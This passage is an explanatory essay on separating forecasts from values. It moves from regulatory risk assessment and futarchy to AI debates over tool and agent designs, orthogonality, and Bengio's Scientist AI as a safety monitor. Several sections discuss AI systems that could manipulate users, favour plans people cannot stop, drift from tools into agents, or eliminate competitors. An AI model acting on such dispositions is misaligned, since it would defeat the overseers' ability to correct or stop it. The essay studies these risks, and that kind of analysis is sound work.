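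These replies don't rebut the argument about the wealth groups, because no probability was in dispute. The modellers had to decide which effects people would be able to see. Publishing the model so that others could rerun it with ten groups would help if the data were detailed enough. Winsberg suggested involving the public in such decisions, but noted that the modellers, who are best able to explain the choices, may not be able to explain them neutrally.

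### Separating risk assessment from risk management

US regulators have tried to organise their work around a division between facts and values. In 1983, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. It distinguished *risk assessment*, which estimates how much harm a hazard may do, from *risk management*, which decides what to do about it. Risk assessment has four steps:

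1. Find out whether a substance can cause harm.
2. Estimate how the harm varies with the dose.
3. Estimate how much of it people are exposed to.
4. Combine these results to describe the risk, including its uncertainties.

Risk managers then consider the result alongside costs, technology, law and public concerns.

*Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* recognises that risk assessment can involve policy as well as science, because assessors have to fill gaps in the evidence with assumptions, such as whether a carcinogen has a threshold. It recommends written guidelines so that assessors choose these assumptions consistently and openly. It also advises against moving risk assessment to a separate organisation, since assessors and managers need to talk to each other.

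Written guidelines let the public argue about an assumption before anyone knows which company it will affect, although the assumption still involves values. Douglas wanted more than this, and in her doctoral thesis, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making* (1998), she argued that nobody can claim risk assessment is free of values and that the regulatory process has to change to accommodate this.

By then the Council had revised its approach. *Understanding Risk* (1996) argued that a technically sound assessment can still fail if it answers the wrong question. It recommended combining analysis with deliberation, so that the people affected by a decision help to define the problem from the start. Residents near a factory might care about asthma as well as cancer, and an assessment that covered only cancer would not address all their concerns.

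*Science and Decisions* (2009) kept the distinction between assessing a risk and managing it, but recommended that officials identify the available options before the assessment begins. Assessors can then concentrate on the information that would help people choose between those options. The report also recommended that the EPA state its default assumptions clearly and explain what evidence would justify departing from them.

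These revisions support one part of the argument against separation, that planners need some idea of what matters before they can forecast usefully. But they didn't require assessors to raise an estimated cancer rate just because cancer is bad.

### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a much stricter division, which he called *futarchy*. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013), he suggested that citizens elect representatives to define a measure of national welfare and that betting markets determine which policies would improve it. The government would adopt a policy if the markets clearly predicted more welfare with it than without it.

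A town could use the same method to decide whether to build a flood barrier:

1. The council defines a welfare score from 0 to 100, covering things like income, health and flood damage.
2. People trade a ticket that will pay $1 for each point of next year's score. If the town doesn't build the barrier, the organisers cancel these trades and refund everyone.
3. People also trade a second ticket, with refunds if the town does build the barrier.
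4. The council compares the two prices on a fixed date and builds the barrier if the first is higher.
5. A year later, the organisers measure the score and pay the holders of whichever ticket still counts.

Suppose the first ticket costs $62 and a trader thinks the score will be 65 if the town builds the barrier. By buying the ticket, she expects to gain $3 if the town builds it and to lose nothing if it doesn't. Traders like her should push the price towards their best estimate.

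The price of the first ticket is a forecast of what will happen *if the town builds the barrier*, which may differ from what the barrier would cause. Suppose the river is equally likely to be dangerous or safe this year:

| River | Score with a barrier | Score without a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 60 | 40 |
| Safe | 76 | 80 |
| Average | 68 | 60 |

The barrier raises the average score by 8. But suppose traders believe that the council has a secret gauge reading and will build the barrier only if the river is dangerous. The first ticket will then trade at $60 and the second at $80, because the town will build only in a dangerous year. The barrier will appear to lower the town's score by 20 points, when it would actually raise the score by 20 in the years when the council would build it. The town's sandbags looked harmful for the same reason.

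The council could fix this by publishing its gauge reading. The prices would then be $60 and $40 in a dangerous year and $76 and $80 in a safe one, and the council could follow them. Alternatively, it could promise to rely only on the prices. If traders believed the promise and knew nothing about the river, the prices would be $68 and $60.

The blogger dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that conditional prices can mislead even when the decision depends only on the market. Traders may expect more news about a policy to arrive before the decision. If the town would adopt the policy only when that news was good, traders will pay more for its ticket in advance. Using prices from just before the decision reduces this problem, but a short trading period may be easier to manipulate.

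Randomisation is a more reliable solution. In 5% of cases, chosen by lottery after trading ends, the council could toss a coin to decide whether to build, and count only the tickets from those cases. Building would then give traders no information about the river, so the prices would be $68 and $60 even if the council kept its secret. The town would lose an average of only 0.2 points per decision compared with always building the barrier. But each ticket would count in only 2.5% of cases, so traders would have little reason to do careful research. A government would also find it hard to defend deciding on a war or a large dam by coin toss. Hanson has suggested a milder version, in which the government randomly rejects a small share of the proposals it would otherwise adopt.

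Even with accurate prices, the welfare measure has to include everything citizens care about. If it leaves out the herons, traders can't profit from predicting what will happen to them. Traders may also value money more after a flood, which would distort the prices.

Most trials have involved cryptocurrency organisations, which can easily define and measure an outcome. MetaDAO, which began using futarchy in 2023, compares the predicted price of its own token if a proposal passes with the predicted price if it fails. This suits people who all want the token to rise, but it does not address the harder problem of agreeing on a measure of public welfare. In 2025, Optimism, another cryptocurrency project, tested markets to choose which projects should receive grants. Forecasters used play money to predict how much each project's deposits would grow if it received a grant. Ranking projects this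 way can favour those that would have grown anyway, so Optimism would also need forecasts of growth without the grant to tell how much difference the money would make.

### Checking a report that claims to be free of values

Readers can look for several kinds of value judgement without knowing the modellers' motives, starting with the choice of outcomes. The South African alcohol model counted only five kinds of harm to health, including road injuries and liver disease. Readers can ask what rule the modellers used to choose the outcomes, and whether an average hides large losses for a small group. If a missing outcome could plausibly change the decision, readers should treat the conclusion as incomplete.

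Default assumptions are often in an appendix. The default in the alcohol model is that home-brewed alcohol replaces 30% of the reduction in recorded drinking, but the model was also run with figures from 0 to 100%, so readers can see how much the results depend on this assumption. The *discount rate*, which determines how much less a future cost counts than a present one, deserves the same treatment, because using a single rate is a choice about how much the future matters. A loss of 100 in twenty years counts as 55 today at a rate of 3%, but only 26 at a rate of 7%.

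Cut-offs for statistical significance can make weak evidence look like evidence of safety. A finding of "no significant effect" may mean that the effect is small, or that the study was too small to detect it. If none of 50 rats develops a tumour, the true rate could still be almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. A reader should look for the largest effect the study could have missed and ask whether it would matter.

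Words for probabilities also need checking. The IPCC defines its terms, but other authors may use them differently or leave them undefined. Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that people reading sentences from IPCC reports tended to interpret these words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Even a reader who knows the scale may not learn enough, because the probability of a "very unlikely" flood could be above or below the town's 8% threshold.

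## Machines designed to predict without having goals

Human experts have hopes, careers and opinions about how much risk is acceptable, and these can influence their forecasts. A machine might do better if its makers gave it no goals. People worried about the dangers of AI have debated such machines for more than a decade, hoping that one built only to answer factual questions would have no reason to deceive anyone. The proposal is also a strict test of whether prediction can be separated from values, because a programmer has to specify every step.

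### Tools and agents

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which was studying how to make an AI that was both more intelligent than people and safe. One of his criticisms, reprinted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the Institute assumed such an AI would be an *agent*, which takes actions to maximise something. He thought it could be a *tool* instead.

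Karnofsky's main example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who doesn't like the route can ignore it or change the settings. In his account, a tool and an agent both start by using existing data to calculate which action would maximise some quantity. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it with its likely effects and some alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can choose whether to build a tool or an agent. He saw no reason to expect deception from a tool, because it doesn't choose what to display in order to maximise anything.

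He had already sketched such a program in a discussion with the programmer Jaan Tallinn:

1. Turn the user's request into a utility function.
2. Go through every possible action and predict its outcome from the data.
3. Calculate the utility of each outcome, keeping the best action found so far.
4. Report the best action to the user.

This program implements the standard view of decision-making. The part that makes predictions receives an action and some data, but never the utility function, so changing the goal can't change a prediction.

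### Why the program can't try every action

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Institute, replied that no real planner could run this loop, because there are too many possible actions. Even a route planner would use something like A*, which searches promising roads first. If that was too slow, he would try weighted A*, which multiplies the estimated distance left by a number greater than 1. This usually saves work, but the program may not find the shortest route.

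Suppose the van with the sandbags can reach the hospital through a mill or across a ford. The last stretch of road is 6 km long from the mill and 3.5 km long from the ford, but the driver hasn't looked up either distance yet.

| First stop | Distance driven | Straight-line distance left | A* score | Score with distance left doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | 4 km | 5 km | 9 | 14 |
| Ford | 7.5 km | 2 km | 9.5 | 11.5 |

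With ordinary A*, the driver finds the 10 km route through the mill. Doubling the estimated distance left makes the driver look beyond the ford first and find an 11 km route. Since 11 is less than the mill's score of 14, the search stops there. The goal and the roads are the same in both cases, but the advice is different.

Yudkowsky concluded that a machine's answer to a hard problem would depend on both its goal and which answers its search method finds easily. The doubled estimates affect only the order of the search, so this doesn't show that the machine's forecasts would be biased. But someone who knows the machine's goal still can't be sure what it will recommend or which better plans it never examined.

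### Deciding what to tell the user

The last step of Karnofsky's program raises a different problem. If someone asked the chess computer Deep Blue why it had chosen a move, the full answer would be a tree of billions of positions. A useful machine has to shorten that answer. A plan to dredge the river might affect the farm's soil, the herons, the price of gravel and the pressure on the old dam. To pick out the relevant consequences and fit them on one page, the machine needs some model of what the council cares about.

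Yudkowsky argued that the idea of a machine that would "just make suggestions" becomes much less reassuring once someone tries to define a good suggestion precisely. The machine might choose a self-fulfilling report if it were selecting for the accuracy of the user's predictions, or a false one if it were selecting for the best outcome.

In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong argued that the rule for writing a good summary would take the place of the agent's utility function. People couldn't find the right rule by comparing summaries, because they wouldn't know what the summaries had left out. Armstrong also worried that the highest-scoring plans would be ones that people never wanted to stop, or didn't want to stop until it was too late. Obviously terrible plans would score low because people would abandon them halfway through. His later post *Tools want to become agents* adds that the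 best plans would often use the machine itself, because it would be one of its owners' most powerful resources.

Some readers replied that a tool ranks plans by how well they would work if someone carried them out, and doesn't rank its own reports by their effects on people. That is a good answer to the worry that the tool would choose its words to manipulate its users, but not to the worry about plans that people won't stop, because a plan is more likely to work if people won't stop it.

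The council could avoid both problems by asking only narrow questions, such as how likely a flood would be if it dredged the river. The machine could answer that without information about what the council valued. But the council would then be doing the planning itself, and it wouldn't ask about the dam if nobody remembered it.

### Choosing what to compute and what to learn

Critics had told Karnofsky that even a tool might have to act to collect data. He replied that it could treat its data as fixed and explain to people what other data they should collect. If this went well, people could gradually let it collect some kinds of data without asking.

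The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that these restrictions would make a tool less intelligent as well as less convenient. A learning program can improve by choosing which parts of its input to concentrate on, how long to compute, which examples to learn from and which experiments to run. Branwen counted these choices as actions. He also thought that an agent with enough data to learn when to act should always do at least as well as a tool, because it can do nothing when acting wouldn't help.

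Suppose a hydrologist wants to estimate the total average flow of two streams and can take only 100 readings. Single readings have a standard deviation of 1 on the north stream and 9 on the south. If she takes 50 readings from each, the variance of her estimate is 1/50 + 81/50 = 1.64. If she takes 10 from the north and 90 from the south, it falls to 1/10 + 81/90 = 1. A program that receives 50 readings from each can't make this improvement, however well it analyses them.

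The best choice also depends on what she wants to know. If only the north stream can flood the town, she may do best to take all 100 readings there, even though the south stream is much harder to predict. The program therefore needs some measure of importance to choose its data well.

Branwen also expected competition to favour agents. If a person's approval takes half the time of a financial trade, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of trading. Firms that removed the person could trade much faster, but would find it harder to stop a mistake.

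Branwen's argument about learning covers very different kinds of action. A program could choose which examples to study without having any means of operating a dredger. So the argument shows that a completely passive predictor would be at a disadvantage, but not that every good predictor needs goals in the outside world.

A program trained only to predict may still behave like an agent. Branwen had thought this danger mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a language model trained to predict text, could imitate agents. People pursuing goals wrote much of its training text, so predicting that text well means predicting how people pursue goals. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how engineers turn language models into agents by connecting them to separate software that converts their text into actions, such as running a program. This division makes the systems easier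 to govern, but it can create bottlenecks and make them sensitive to how the parts are connected. Karnofsky's two steps are still fairly separate in such a system, but that separation also makes it easy to replace "display the answer" with "carry it out".

### Whether any goal can go with any level of intelligence

A predictor that anyone could use for any purpose would support the *orthogonality thesis*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. Yudkowsky distinguished two forms in *Orthogonality Thesis*. In the *weak* form, for any goal that is feasible to work towards, such as making as many paperclips as possible, there is a possible agent that pursues it. In the *strong* form, such an agent needn't be any more complicated or inefficient than the goal requires.

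Yudkowsky supported the thesis by imagining aliens who pay people a million dollars for every paperclip. People could easily work out how many paperclips a policy would produce, and look for one that produced more. These are factual questions, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could answer them the same way. He connected this with Hume's distinction between what is and what ought to be. People may need facts to decide whether to go outside, but they can find out whether it is sunny without deciding what they ought to do.

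The thesis doesn't cover impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong also excluded goals too complex for the agent to use and goals about the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be an idiot.

Armstrong used question-answering machines, or *oracles*, to defend this narrower version. Suppose someone connects an AI of ordinary human ability to an oracle far more intelligent than any person. The AI thinks of possible actions, asks the oracle what each would lead to, and chooses whichever best serves its goal. The combined system is a highly intelligent agent, and its designers could have given it almost any goal. Armstrong argued that anyone who rejects the thesis would have to believe such oracles are impossible.

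This argument has the same weakness as Karnofsky's loop. If the ordinary AI has to think of every plan itself, perfect answers from the oracle may not make it much better at planning. Asking about every plan would take too long, even for a problem as small as the council's ten yearly decisions about the river. The AI could instead ask the oracle for the plan that would best achieve its goal, but then the oracle has to search for plans as well as predict their results. Armstrong also included general planners in his argument, which support the thesis much better than oracles that only forecast the results of plans someone else has suggested.

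One reader objected that an AI might need philosophical ability to improve beyond a certain point, and that this ability might also lead it to adopt a particular goal. Armstrong accepted that this was possible but thought it very unlikely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* instead criticizes people who defend the claim that unusual combinations of intelligence and motivation are possible, then argue as if the two had almost no connection. Showing that an AI with the goal of making paperclips is possible doesn't show how likely anyone is to build one.

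### Minds that may not divide neatly

In 2024, Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the institute where Yudkowsky worked, proposed the *obliqueness thesis* as an alternative. She used "diagonal" for anything that converges on a single answer as intelligence increases, and "orthogonal" for anything that doesn't depend on intelligence. Taylor argued that minds generally don't divide into diagonal beliefs and orthogonal values, as people often imagine, because they have *oblique* parts that change with intelligence without converging completely.

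She argues that agents express their goals using concepts, and that better knowledge can change those concepts. Suppose a town wants to prevent floods, and thinks of a flood as the river overflowing its banks. It then learns that groundwater can rise into cellars while the river stays low. The town has to decide whether this is the kind of flood it wanted to prevent, because neither its old goal nor the new measurements settle the question.

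Taylor also used *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that haven't yet been proved or disproved. Some statements can't be proved or disproved at all, so their final probabilities can differ between versions of the method. But the method also keeps adjusting these probabilities to fit the other probabilities it assigns, so they are neither entirely fixed by intelligence nor entirely free to vary. Taylor guessed that values were about 3 degrees away from being diagonal, and a reader suggested 60, but Taylor said she wasn't sure what question her guess answered.

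Defenders of orthogonality replied that Yudkowsky's strong form already allows for goals that are hard to understand or work towards. If nobody can settle a mathematical question that a goal depends on, that difficulty comes from the goal itself. Taylor's argument doesn't refute the weak form either, since that form requires only that suitable agents are possible. The argument is a stronger objection to the idea that engineers could write down a goal once and leave it unchanged while the rest of the mind became much more intelligent.

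The town can still separate its forecasts from its values for most practical purposes. If it changes which events count as floods, it can ask a new question, and the old forecast will still be correct for the old definition.

### What selection might favour

In 2026, the debate turned to which goals would survive training and competition. In the essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, the blogger lumpenspace accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence doesn't guarantee human morality, but disputes that we should expect a self-improving AI to keep a simple goal it happened to acquire in training. A paperclip-maker would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip as its understanding of the world changed. Competitors that aimed directly at becoming more capable wouldn't have to do this work, so they should tend to win.

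Critics objected that the strong thesis is about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build, not about what competition would produce. An AI might also eliminate its competitors before selection could change its goals. lumpenspace considered this the strongest objection, but replied that staying in control would require a great deal of intelligence. Another reader pointed out that ants are very successful without being very intelligent, and that huge numbers of simple, fast-copying programs might outcompete a few clever ones.

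*Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* argues that selection shapes beliefs and goals together. A worm with 302 neurons can avoid heat, but it can't want a job because it has no concept of one. Even a very intelligent agent must be simpler than the world that contains it, so some goals will be too complicated for it to represent. A reader replied that Yudkowsky had already included this, too, in what he meant by the difficulty of a goal.

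These arguments are about which agents are likely to exist, and neither side supported them with experiments. The essays give a reason not to assume that a system is a pure predictor just because its designers intended it to be one, because training is also a form of selection and its results depend on what it rewards. They don't show that wanting something makes it seem more probable.

### The priorities hidden in an average

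Training a language model rewards accurate predictions of text. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Its error is −log<sub>2</sub> *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average error over a large body of text. Grouping the text by subject gives:

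**Average error = sum over subjects of (share of the text × average error on that subject)**

No utility function appears in this formula, but each subject has a weight, which is its share of the text. Suppose a million tokens of local writing include 50,000 about football and 500 about the old dam, and the model has room to learn only one more set of facts. Learning about football would reduce its error by 0.1 bits on each football token, or 5,000 bits in total. Learning about the dam would reduce its error by 4 bits on each dam token, but only 2,000 bits in total, so training favours football. This result follows from the decision to count every token equally, and it doesn't require anyone to decide that football is more important.

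The same thing happens within a sentence. In "the dam is not safe", the objective gives no extra weight to "not", although a mistake there could kill people. Branwen pointed out that people use a low average error as a substitute for what they really want, such as finding a particular photograph.

The council could give tokens about the dam ten times the weight. Learning about the dam would then be worth 20,000 bits, so training would favour it over football. This wouldn't train the model to exaggerate, because the weight depends on the subject and not on how the text continues.

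The choice of text can cause a different problem, even for a perfect model. Suppose a river floods in 10% of seasons, and the local newspaper is ten times as likely to print a story about the river in a flood season as in a dry one. Floods will then account for 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%, of these stories. A model that gives a 53% chance that the next story will report a flood is calibrated about the newspaper, but anyone who treats this as the chance of a flood will overestimate it about fivefold. The editor's view of what matters has raised the apparent probability, although nobody designed or trained the model to exaggerate.

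### A scientist without an agenda

In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a system called *Scientist AI*, which would try to explain the world instead of imitating people or pleasing them. It would have two main parts. One would generate theories that could explain the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of uncertainty, so the system wouldn't have to rely on a single theory. In simplified form:

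**P(answer) = sum over theories of P(theory, given the data) × P(answer, given the theory)**

For example, suppose the system assigns a 90% probability to the theory that the old dam is sound, which implies an 8% chance of a flood, and 10% to the theory that the dam is weak, which implies a 28% chance. Its answer would be 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 28% = 10%.

Such a system could treat the newspaper's stories as evidence to explain. If it worked out how much the newspaper favoured flood seasons, it could correct for this and recover the true 10%. It could also treat a mayor's statement that the dam is safe as something the mayor had a reason to say, whether or not the statement is true.

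Bengio and his colleagues wanted to keep the system free of goals by training it to give the probabilities that the evidence supports, instead of rewarding it for what happens after it answers. A perfectly trained system would answer each question with the one correct probability, given its data and starting assumptions, so it could not choose a different answer to bring about an outcome it preferred.

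They also suggested using Scientist AI to check AI agents' actions. Before an agent opened a sluice gate, for instance, the system could estimate the chance of serious harm, and other software would block the action if that chance was too high. People would still have to decide what counted as serious harm and how much risk to accept. A cautious council might base its decision on the 28% from the worst plausible theory, but it should still publish 10% as the forecast.

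The design still faces the problems that Yudkowsky and Branwen raised. No computer can consider every theory, so the system needs a way to choose which ones to develop. If none of its theories allows for a weak dam, it will report 8%, and careful averaging over those theories won't reveal the mistake. If it also recommends experiments, someone has to decide which uncertainties are worth reducing. A real system will only approximate the ideal probabilities, and the argument that it has no freedom to pursue a goal is weaker where the approximation is poor.

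People could also turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. Bengio and his colleagues recognised this risk, which the design can't prevent without some control over who uses the system and how. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. The original proposal was a research plan and didn't test a complete system, so its case for prediction without goals rested on theory.
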